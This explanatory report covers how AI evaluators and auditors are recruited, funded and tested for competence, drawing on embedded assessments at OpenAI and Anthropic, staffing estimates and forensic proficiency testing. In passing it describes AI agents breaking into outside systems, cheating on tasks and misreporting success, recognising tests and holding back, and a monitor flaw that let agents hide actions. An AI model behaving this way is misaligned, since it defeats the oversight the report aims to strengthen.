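# Recruiting and qualifying AI evaluators and auditors, in ordinary times and in emergencies

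## What AI evaluators and auditors do

AI evaluators test AI systems to find out what the systems can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards hold. AI auditors check a system, or a company's practices and claims, against stated criteria and report a finding. Many organisations do both jobs, and everyday usage doesn't always distinguish them. For example, Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes evaluators as people who "audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them". Most of the work described below concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

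Specialists distinguish evaluation from auditing in different ways. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any measurement or analysis of a model or of the organisation that runs it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. It defines an audit as a combination of the two, based on non-public information. A narrower definition of evaluation, testing the model itself, is more useful for recruitment because checking a company requires different skills.

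### One test, two jobs

A hypothetical developer's safety policy requires it to restrict access to a model before release if the model can break into a defended company network without human help. To test for this, an evaluator sets up a simulated network, hides a short string of text in a protected file and gives the model the tools a hacker would use. Security specialists call this kind of exercise capture the flag. Because a model's output varies between attempts, the evaluator runs the exercise 40 times, and the model reaches the file in 12 of the 40 attempts. The result of the evaluation is that figure, together with the model version, the tools and the time allowed.

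The auditor reports whether the developer kept to its policy. This means finding out whether the developer tested the version that it later released, who decided whether 12 successes in 40 crossed the policy's threshold, and whether the restrictions took effect before the release. The auditor reads test records, minutes and access logs, and interviews the staff who signed off. The audit can reach a different verdict from the evaluation, because a developer with a dangerous model passes if it followed the policy, and a developer with a harmless one fails if it skipped a required test.

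The audit still depends on the evaluation it checks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reviewers should ask whether capture-the-flag exercises measure real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. If the 40 runs measured puzzle-solving, an auditor who looks only at dates and signatures may issue a false pass, a report of no serious defect where there is one. The audit also depends on the policy, since a developer that sets its threshold too high can follow its own rule and still release something dangerous. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to hold companies to regulations and industry best practice as well as to their own policies. They also propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much the auditor took on trust. They consider the lowest level the best of current practice and the top two not yet feasible. At the highest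 level, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

### An engagement from scope to reply

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) details the terms of one engagement. Staff from Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will serve as embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a developer, ideally with access close to that of its employees.

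The evaluator and the developer first agree on a scope. Transluce will examine how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting the way a task is graded). Apollo Research, which is assessing OpenAI at about the same time, has framed its scope as four claims to check, including that training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers and that any reasoning behind such subversion would be detectable. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) argues for building assessments around claims that an evaluator can verify or falsify. Such claims give an assessment a clear point of failure, which a general instruction to look for problems lacks. The developer still influences the scope. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent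 assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged its work with METR, another non-profit evaluator, would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed.

Under its contract with OpenAI, Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Disputes go to a contact person at OpenAI, then to its executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also approach directly. Anthropic, by contrast, pays the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluators, though it says that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Evaluators that refuse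 fees can still depend on the companies in other ways. METR has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

How much evaluators can find out depends on their access. From early December, Transluce will have six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal to OpenAI. Its staff can read the models' raw chains of thought (the working that a model writes out before it answers), transcripts of earlier tests, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined, and it says this access is not "employee-like". Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom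 OpenAI has approved in advance. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that colleagues "help you find your blind spots" and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to others and that no standards for embedded work exist yet. Developers, for their part, worry that an evaluator might take trade secrets to a rival.

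Testing takes several forms. An evaluator who wants to confirm a developer's result reruns the same test with the same prompts and scoring. An evaluator who doubts the developer's method uses a different method, and an adversarial tester attacks the safeguards as a criminal would. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an adversarial test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites on a user's behalf. A team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government institute, found two security flaws in the product. The team at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after further analysis it combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time.

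Evaluators often lack the time for that kind of persistence. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, had an agreement for five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before its release, but got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for the conditions of such work, says it often needs 20 business days or more. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

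Interpreting the results is probably the hardest step. A low score on a hacking test may mean that the model cannot hack, that the evaluator set the test up badly, or that the model recognised the test and held back. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" where they believe someone is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, finds it very difficult to show that results hold outside the settings tested. But he thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems that cheat at tasks are not doing so in pursuit of some long-term goal.

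Next the evaluators write their report, and the developer usually sees it first. Transluce keeps editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of confidential material, and the contract bars Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models. The full version goes to the board's safety committee. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator thezvi, reproduces Apollo's terms, which also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

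An engagement ends with the company's response to the findings. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to review OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. They found flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators said they had not verified the fixes. Readers of the summary therefore have independent evidence of the flaws but only the company's word that they were fixed. Even a verified fix soon goes out of date, because developers keep changing their models. Brundage and colleagues propose that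 each finding should come with the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they change.

### Who does the work

Specialist research organisations do much of the testing. METR is known for measuring how well models carry out AI research on their own, and Apollo Research for detecting scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. Transluce studies model behaviour more broadly and builds tools for others to use.

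Commercial firms in the field have different specialities. Goodfire, which specialises in analysing the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI to monitor and debug training runs. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes Goodfire more like a specialist contractor than an auditor. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, sells AI assurance alongside its older services. In *Schellman CEO*, its chief executive, Desai (2026), criticises the current arrangements for AI auditing, a subject in which her firm has a commercial interest.

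Accounting firms have experience with the audit side of the work, which involves examining confidential records and issuing an opinion that outsiders rely on. Among consultants, Accenture has the most prominent role. Its AI business Faculty will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, in which it promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies. On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Whether Accenture could meet that condition depends on how much its other business with Anthropic is worth to it.

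Governments have their own testers, mainly CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. Both work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, and they bring knowledge of national security that private evaluators may lack. Academics mostly contribute methods and criticism. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that researchers don't yet know how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that evaluations become less accurate as the systems grow more complex.

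Formal credentials play little part in any of this so far; the Frontier Model Forum describes standards for qualification and accreditation as being at an early stage. Four terms recur in proposals to change that:

- Certification is confirmation by a recognised body that a person has met a standard of competence.
- Accreditation is confirmation that an organisation is fit to certify, test or audit.
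- Registration is entry on an official list, which may require disclosure without any test of skill.
- A licence is legal permission to do the work, and anyone who practises without one breaks the law.

In US defence contracting, by comparison, a non-profit called The Cyber AB accredits the organisations that assess contractors' cybersecurity (Smith, 2026, *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*). The contractor receives the certificate at the end of that process, so "certificate" does not always refer to a person's competence.

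### Why demand jumped in 2026

During 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems while developers were testing the agents' ability to hack. The best-known case was the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised similar access. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for the work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports that the partnership is not exclusive, and that Anthropic plans to bring in other evaluators and Accenture plans to work for other developers.

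On 29 September President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories agreed to four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose its own. California passed laws on verification organisations and on a registry of evaluators.

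OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the accord. thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of what Altman had promised in September.

Fuller assessments would take far more labour. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper, recommends continuous assessment inside each frontier developer, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The assessments should cover at least the monitoring of the developer's AI agents, the security controls on those agents and the alignment of its models. This plan would require a standing team of evaluators at every frontier developer, whereas SecureBio's test of Astra took four working days.

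## How large the shortage is, and what is short

The best-known independent evaluators employ a few dozen people each, while the companies they test employ thousands. A small team can check a large company if the questions are narrow enough, so this gap doesn't prove a shortage, but the evaluators say they can't keep up. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and head, has called METR and its peers "woefully under-resourced compared to the scale and pace of AI development", in a statement quoted in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in*. She said they were struggling to build benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) fast enough, respond to developers' safety claims and run all the evaluations that companies and governments ask for.

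NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, had concluded before the rush of 2026 that the supply of capable evaluators was lagging behind AI development. Specialists disagree about the cause. Some blame a lack of skilled people, others blame a lack of independent funding, and others say developers give evaluators too little time and access.

### Staff, pay and funding

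METR had 20 employees in March 2024, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Business Insider later put the figure at around 35, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* (September 2026). In October, CNBC (2026) reported fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR therefore grew to at most two and a half times its March 2024 size in about two and a half years.

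METR's funding grew much faster. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, and about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. METR's job postings offered salaries of up to $503,000, which shows what it will pay the people it most wants to hire, but not what a typical evaluator earns.

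Other evaluators are also growing. CNBC reported that Vals AI, a for-profit company, went from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. It specialises in benchmarks for industry-specific tasks, so its new staff don't necessarily add to the number of people who can investigate a frontier developer. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and runs benchmarks, received $22.7 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. The same funder had granted it $8.5 million in April 2025.

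No one appears to have published a count of the whole field. Any count would depend on whether it included benchmark builders, consultants and academics. Even METR's headcount includes operations and policy staff. California's planned registry of AI auditors may provide a partial count.

### An estimate of the labour needed

In a footnote, Brundage and colleagues explain that whether there are enough auditors depends on how many companies need auditing and how often, how wide-ranging and thorough each audit is, and how many qualified people are available. A simple formula turns most of those factors into an estimate:

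staff needed = developers × audits per developer a year × person-weeks per audit ÷ working weeks a year

Suppose 8 developers each have 2 audits a year, each audit takes 120 person-weeks (a person-week is one person's full-time work for a week), and each auditor works 44 weeks a year. The audits then require 1,920 person-weeks a year, or about 44 full-time staff. All four inputs are assumptions, but real values for some of them are available from recent engagements.

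In February 2025, METR listed eight companies with published frontier safety policies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic issued risk reports in February and August 2026, and METR reviewed sections of both, so two audits per company a year would match that schedule. GovAI has proposed public reports at least every quarter, which would mean at least four audits per company a year if each report needed a full audit.

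The largest audit with published staffing is Apollo Research's at OpenAI, which thezvi describes as six people working for four months, or about 104 person-weeks if all six worked full time. At the other extreme, METR and Redwood Research used two people for three weeks, or six person-weeks, to attack OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents.

| Input | Assumed value | Alternative value | Staff needed if only this input changes |
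|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 8 | 8 (companies on METR's list) | 44 |
| Audits per developer a year | 2 | 4 (GovAI's quarterly reports) | 87 |
| Person-weeks per audit | 120 | 6 (monitoring review) to 104 (Apollo) | 2 to 38 |
| Working weeks a year | 44 | 40 to 48 (also an assumption) | 48 to 40 |

Doubling any of the first three inputs doubles the answer. In practice the person-weeks per audit matter most, because the two real engagements differ by a factor of about 17 due to their scope. Six person-weeks went to an attack on one monitoring system, while Apollo's 104 will go to checking four claims about whether models subvert their developers. Neither engagement covers all three of the subjects that GovAI wants assessed. A separate team of Apollo's size for each subject would bring an audit to 312 person-weeks and the total to about 113 staff.

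The estimate also assumes that auditors spend all their time auditing. Barnes's list of unfinished work includes developing the science of risk assessment, and if auditors spent half their time on research, the number needed would rise from 44 to 87.

Embedded teams would require additional people. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR researchers access close to that of its employees. Teams of that size at eight developers would take 48 people, and even that may be too few. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the researchers' open letter from September, calls for each developer to embed several organisations covering different risks. Two teams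 of six at each of the eight developers would take 96 people.

Depending on the assumptions, the field needs between a few dozen and a few hundred people. That is tiny compared with the accounting profession, but even the basic estimate of 44 would take up almost all of METR's staff. The salaries are affordable. If all 44 people earned the highest salary METR advertises, they would cost about $22 million a year, less than a third of the commitments METR raised in six months.

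### Too few skilled people

Barnes told Business Insider that METR had raised substantial funding but was struggling to hire enough researchers, and that the problem was talent rather than money. METR's funding has outpaced its hiring, which is consistent with her account but would also happen if the money had arrived too recently to spend. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was still asking donors for about $5 million for each main line of work in 2026, and recruiting senior researchers takes months even when there are plenty of them.

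METR has also given a more cheerful account of its recruitment. Its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, credits "strong interest from candidates" for several hires, including researchers from top PhD programmes. Each account suited its audience, because a progress report reassures donors that their money is well spent and an interview about a talent shortage may attract applicants.

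There can be a shortage even when many people apply, if few of them can do the most senior jobs. METR has advertised for someone who can set a research agenda for a team, hire and develop researchers, and check work across several problems to "catch things going wrong early". Someone with a new PhD may be an excellent tester and still be years away from being able to do that job. The lack of senior people also limits how many juniors an organisation can take on, because somebody has to check their work.

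Many of the people with the right experience work for the companies that need auditing. Anthropic told NTIA that talent was concentrated inside private AI labs, which reduced the capacity for independent evaluation. Hiring these people creates a conflict of interest if they still own shares in a former employer. Brundage and colleagues point out that employees of private companies often can't sell their shares at short notice. NTIA warned that demand for people who are both qualified and strictly independent could exceed supply. Looser independence rules would make more people eligible but might lower the quality of the audits.

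The shortage is probably uneven across specialities. Brundage and colleagues say that information security audits already have a more established supply of assessors, including penetration testers, who break into clients' systems to find weaknesses. No comparable industry exists for testing whether a model is covertly working against its developer.

### Too little independent money

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, gave CNBC a different explanation: "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money." He wants to know who will pay, and he described the worry of an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy non-profit Fathom, likewise expects evaluators that depend on the labs for revenue to start "rubber-stamping" to stay in favour. Fathom campaigns for government-licensed verification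 organisations, so he has a stake in that view.

By this standard, the totals that evaluators raise are a poor guide to the shortage. Anthropic expects to invest a billion dollars in its partnership with Accenture, which will pay for a lot of evaluation, but all the money comes from a company under evaluation. METR's $71 million is much more independent, because METR takes no funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But that money has eased the problem for one famous organisation, and a new or little-known evaluator can't count on similar support.

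METR still relies heavily on free use of developers' models. In March 2026, thieves stole an API key for one of METR's accounts and used $600,000 of donated credits over three weeks, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. METR didn't notice, partly because its own experiments routinely use many credits. If developers stopped donating credits, METR would have to pay for its testing or do less of it.

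Other costs are rising too. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, one that would require models to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A few dozen would cost millions of dollars before any testing began.

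*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed a common fund to which each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The paper estimated this at roughly $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to the auditing fees that large listed companies pay. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, so a developer couldn't punish an unwelcome report by hiring somebody else, though the developer would still decide what the assessors could see. Three companies contributing $10 million each would cover the $22 million salary bill estimated above.

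### Too little access and time

Some evaluators told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days rather than weeks to study a model before its release. Testers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how many requests they can send, so hiring more people doesn't increase the number of tests they can run. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says the short testing periods, limited access and expensive benchmarks all arise because companies provide access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

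Evaluators don't need the developer's permission if they wait until a model is public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its past evaluations, including two from early 2025 that METR did without company involvement, on the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. But waiting for release is too late for dangers that arise while a developer is still training a model or using it internally, as happened with the attack on Hugging Face.

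Research on evaluation in Africa supports the view that skill isn't enough. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. It distinguishes control over a test's design from control over the resources the test needs, such as computing power, data, funding and access to models. Evaluators who controlled only the design never achieved more than partial independence. In one joint exercise, Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the published record doesn't show them running any models.

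The sample is small, and the evidence comes from documents, which may leave out informal work. Adan and colleagues also group funding with access to models, so their results can't show which matters more. But the results suggest that a country or organisation could train excellent evaluators and still depend on somebody else to run the tests.

Access also depends on whether a developer's employees feel free to talk. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now "afraid to speak". OpenAI disputed their account. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs are unlikely to volunteer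 information to an assessor.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is an example of a developer offering more access. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers and has given up the right to block their publications, though it can ask METR to remove a few kinds of material, such as customer data. METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access. SecureBio, on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, conducts narrow reviews and needs permission to publish.

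Krell criticised the arrangement for the labour it requires. "Employee-level access means employee-level volume," he told Global Security Mag, and he expects six people to spend most of their capacity keeping up with internal reviews, training records and incident reports. He contrasted them with the resident examiners at large banks, who work in bigger teams, rotate their staff and follow procedures established over decades. If he is right, better access makes the shortage of people worse because it gives evaluators more to read. More staff would help METR immediately at Anthropic, but would help less at OpenAI until the terms of access improve, because assessors there need approval to talk to most employees.

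### How far AI tools can replace staff

AI agents could reduce the person-weeks per audit, the input that matters most in the estimate. METR found that agents inside AI companies complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress is easy to verify, but are much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary. In an audit, agents are well suited to setting up a simulated network and running a test hundreds of times, and METR has released Hawk, a free platform for running evaluations at large scale. Deciding whether a model failed a test on purpose, however, requires judgement that agents are weak at.

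An experiment described in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) found a similar split. AI agents worked on research questions from two papers, and the papers' original authors graded the results. Nine of the experiment's eleven coauthors had expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents didn't. The research itself was less impressive, and one reviewer called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre, and hard to understand". Grading required people who had already spent months on the same questions, which limited the experiment to five runs on two papers. Five runs are too few to establish how reliable agents are, but they show that checking an agent's research may require more expertise than supervising its code.

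Automated tests can also stop being useful as models improve. By early 2026, Anthropic's models had reached the top of the scale on most of its tests of autonomous work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) reports that Anthropic therefore judged one model's research abilities mainly by surveying 16 of its own staff. An outside reviewer then has to decide how much to trust those employees' opinions, and running tests faster doesn't help with that.

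METR reports that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to have finished it, and that some apparently successful runs on long tasks turned out to be cheating. An evaluator who delegates work to an agent has to check the agent's reports for the same behaviour.

How much labour AI agents save depends on how long people take to check their work. Suppose, for illustration, that agents can take over half of a 120-person-week audit. If checking their work takes a quarter as long as doing it, the audit falls to 75 person-weeks and the field needs about 27 staff instead of 44. If checking takes three-quarters as long, the audit still needs 105 person-weeks and the field needs about 38 staff. The remaining work would mostly be judgement and review, for which METR already has trouble finding people, so AI tools may reduce the need for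 junior staff more than for senior staff.

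## What makes an evaluator competent, and how to test it

An organisation that wants more senior evaluators needs a way to recognise them. Evaluators are competent at a specific kind of work, such as finding out whether a model can break into a company network, if they reliably get the right answer. A field as wide as "AI safety" is too broad for a claim of competence. A CV shows a candidate's knowledge, experience and reputation, but these are not the same as competence.

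Forensic science relied on credentials for a long time. Courts let firearms examiners testify that a bullet came from a suspect's gun because judges assumed that training and years of practice made the examiners accurate. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, report wide agreement today that credentials alone don't predict performance well enough. Practitioners' own confidence is no better a guide. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes an earlier survey that asked 183 forensic examiners to estimate how often their disciplines declare a false match. Some said such an error was impossible, others said it happened half the time, and 79% could not cite a source for their estimate.

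### The skills

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest recent list of skills. The paper is about independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed outside bodies of experts that assess whether an AI system meets set criteria for safety, risk and trustworthiness. The skills include adversarial testing, data analysis, controlled experiments, interviewing and knowledge of the setting in which people use a system. Brundage and colleagues add expertise in security and governance.

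The table shows how eight skills apply to the earlier hypothetical network test, in which the model succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts.

| Skill | What it involves in the network test |
|---|---|
| Experiment design | Fixing the tools, the time limit and the threshold for danger before the runs begin |
| Adversarial testing | Attacking the safeguards as a criminal would, and combining flaws that look harmless separately |
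| Statistics | Working out that 12 successes in 40 runs fit a true success rate of anywhere from about 17% to 47% |
| Domain knowledge | Judging whether the simulated network resembles one that a real company defends |
| Security practice | Keeping the model away from real computers and the developer's secrets away from rivals |
| Interviewing | Learning from staff who approved the release and what they knew at the time |
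| Audit method | Tracing each of the company's claims to a record, and matching the tested version to the released one |
| Knowing when evidence falls short | Declining to give a verdict that the runs and records can't support |

Interviewing may be the least familiar of these to someone who trained as a machine-learning researcher. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried to make it teachable. They wrote separate questions for each group involved with a system, from the leaders who commission it to the people it affects, and a rubric for comparing the answers and documents with best practice. They tested the method on a tool that labels business documents and one that helps a public agency allocate housing, and found problems specific to each. They also interviewed six experts about the method. But they had designed it themselves, and neither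 tool resembles a frontier model, so it is unclear how well a newcomer would do with the same questions at OpenAI.

The last skill in the table, withholding a conclusion the evidence doesn't support, is easy to neglect because a client who commissions a report expects a conclusion. Suppose the developer's policy restricts any model that succeeds more than 25% of the time. If a model succeeds in 12 of 40 runs, its observed rate of 30% is over the threshold, but its true rate could easily be below it. A competent evaluator asks for more runs or reports that the result doesn't settle the question. Kalkar and colleagues list four things an experienced evaluator should be able to demonstrate: designing evaluations, applying methods, interpreting results and this restraint. They also want evaluators to start without a preferred finding. They worry that evaluators and developers' staff often share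 friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter, so both groups may overlook the same things.

### Teams, and a hacker asked about biology

Hardly anyone could do all eight jobs well, so competent evaluation often takes a team. For some work, the team also needs people with firsthand knowledge of the setting. For example, Kalkar and colleagues say that when a team tests whether AI tools are accessible, the testers should include people with disabilities, and some of the tests should take place in homes and workplaces.

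A team can fail even when each member is competent. Suppose a tester finds that the model breaks into the network far more often when it has a particular tool, but mentions this only in a technical appendix. The auditor, who has never run such a test, approves a release with the tool switched on. Both did their own jobs properly, so testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem. Testing a team therefore means giving it a whole case, from the first records to the final report. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* offers a precedent from veterinary laboratories, with a test that covers the investigation of an unknown poison rather than a single chemical measurement.

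Competence at one kind of audit doesn't automatically carry over to another. If a developer asks a hacking specialist to judge whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, much of the specialist's skill is still useful, including the ability to design experiments, get round a model's safeguards and keep good records.

Judging the model's answers is harder in a biology test than in the network test, where evaluators only need to check whether the model retrieved the hidden text. No responsible evaluator would let someone follow the model's instructions to a finished weapon, so evaluators have to use safer substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work. Somebody must then decide whether the advice would work, whether it would help a beginner, and whether it adds anything to a textbook. The hacking specialist could run a test written by biologists and report the score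 accurately, but couldn't tell whether the questions covered the steps that matter or whether a fluent answer was wrong. The specialist might wrongly clear a dangerous model, or raise an alarm over something that any biology student knows. Specialised knowledge also lets outside evaluators think of new ways to probe a system, according to NPR.

The specialist should therefore work with a biologist. Kalkar and colleagues propose recognising IVOs for defined categories of work rather than for AI in general, so an organisation that may evaluate AI tutors in classrooms wouldn't automatically be allowed to assess hacking abilities. An organisation without all the expertise it needs could form a consortium or hire subcontractors, with one lead organisation accountable for the result. Brundage and colleagues also favour this. But like the hacking specialist, a lead organisation that doesn't know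 biology can't judge a biologist's report, so it needs independent evidence that the biologist is good.

Skill at testing models doesn't guarantee skill at testing the systems built from them. An evaluator with an excellent record on models may never have tested one together with its tools, monitoring and human supervisors. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) uses aviation as a comparison. It attributes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, largely to failures in how parts of the system worked together: Boeing's control software went into service without adequate review, and pilots weren't trained to deal with its errors. Aircraft certification requires tests at the level where a fault would occur, so a fault in the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. AI auditors have little experience of such tests.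 Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that made the connections between parts a central concern. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed an approach rather than applying an existing one.

### Proficiency tests

In a proficiency test, a practitioner works on cases whose right answers the tester knows. Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI evaluators take such tests, as forensic examiners do, and that some of the tests be hidden in routine work. Test providers would follow ISO/IEC 17043, an international standard for their competence, impartiality and consistency. Under an earlier edition of the standard, described in *Interlaboratory Comparative Tests in Ready-Mixed Concrete Quality Assessment*, at least two laboratories test the same or similar objects under conditions fixed in advance, and the provider compares their results against criteria it has already set.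 For AI, the provider could train a model to misbehave in circumstances that only the provider knows, then give that model to several evaluators.

Forensic science has decades of experience with these tests, much of it discouraging. Firearms examiners commonly take tests from Collaborative Testing Services (CTS), a commercial provider, and their error rates are generally 1% or less. But the tests are usually easy for a competent examiner, and the company's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them easier. Laboratories can use purchased tests to meet their accreditation requirements, so a formal testing requirement doesn't guarantee a demanding test.

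In 2023 CTS sent out a harder test. Examiners received sample bullets from a known gun and had to decide whether four other bullets, none of which came from that gun, matched it. One came from a different type of firearm and was easy to rule out. On the other three, 19% of the answers were false matches, about a third correctly ruled the gun out, and almost half were "inconclusive".

The examiners' professional association investigated and found fault with their decisions. Some had assumed that a match must be present, and others had misunderstood their laboratory's policy on inconclusive answers and guessed. Scurich and Albright argue that the test was also at fault. Bullets from the same gun carried clearer marks in some kits than in others, so nobody could separate the examiners' skill from the quality of their kits.

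The scoring rule made an even larger difference. CTS accepted "inconclusive" as correct because it was the most common answer. Under that rule, 81% of the answers on the three harder bullets were right. If only a correct exclusion counts, the figure falls to 32%. Leaving out inconclusive answers, as some commentators prefer, raises the false-match rate to more than a third. An AI test provider would also have to decide how to score inconclusive answers, and would have to do so before seeing the results. Knowing when evidence is insufficient is one of the skills being tested, so "cannot tell" should earn full marks if the provider deliberately left out the decisive record, and no marks if the record was available.

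Scurich and Albright recommend asking examiners how confident they are in each judgement. These ratings show how well an examiner separates true matches from false ones, which a count of right and wrong answers can hide. They also recommend tests that vary in difficulty, since a test that nearly everyone passes can't distinguish a good examiner from a barely adequate one. Giving everyone the same material should be easier in AI than in ballistics, because a provider can copy files exactly. Some of those files should contain no defects, so that candidates don't learn to expect one.

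### Tests hidden in routine work

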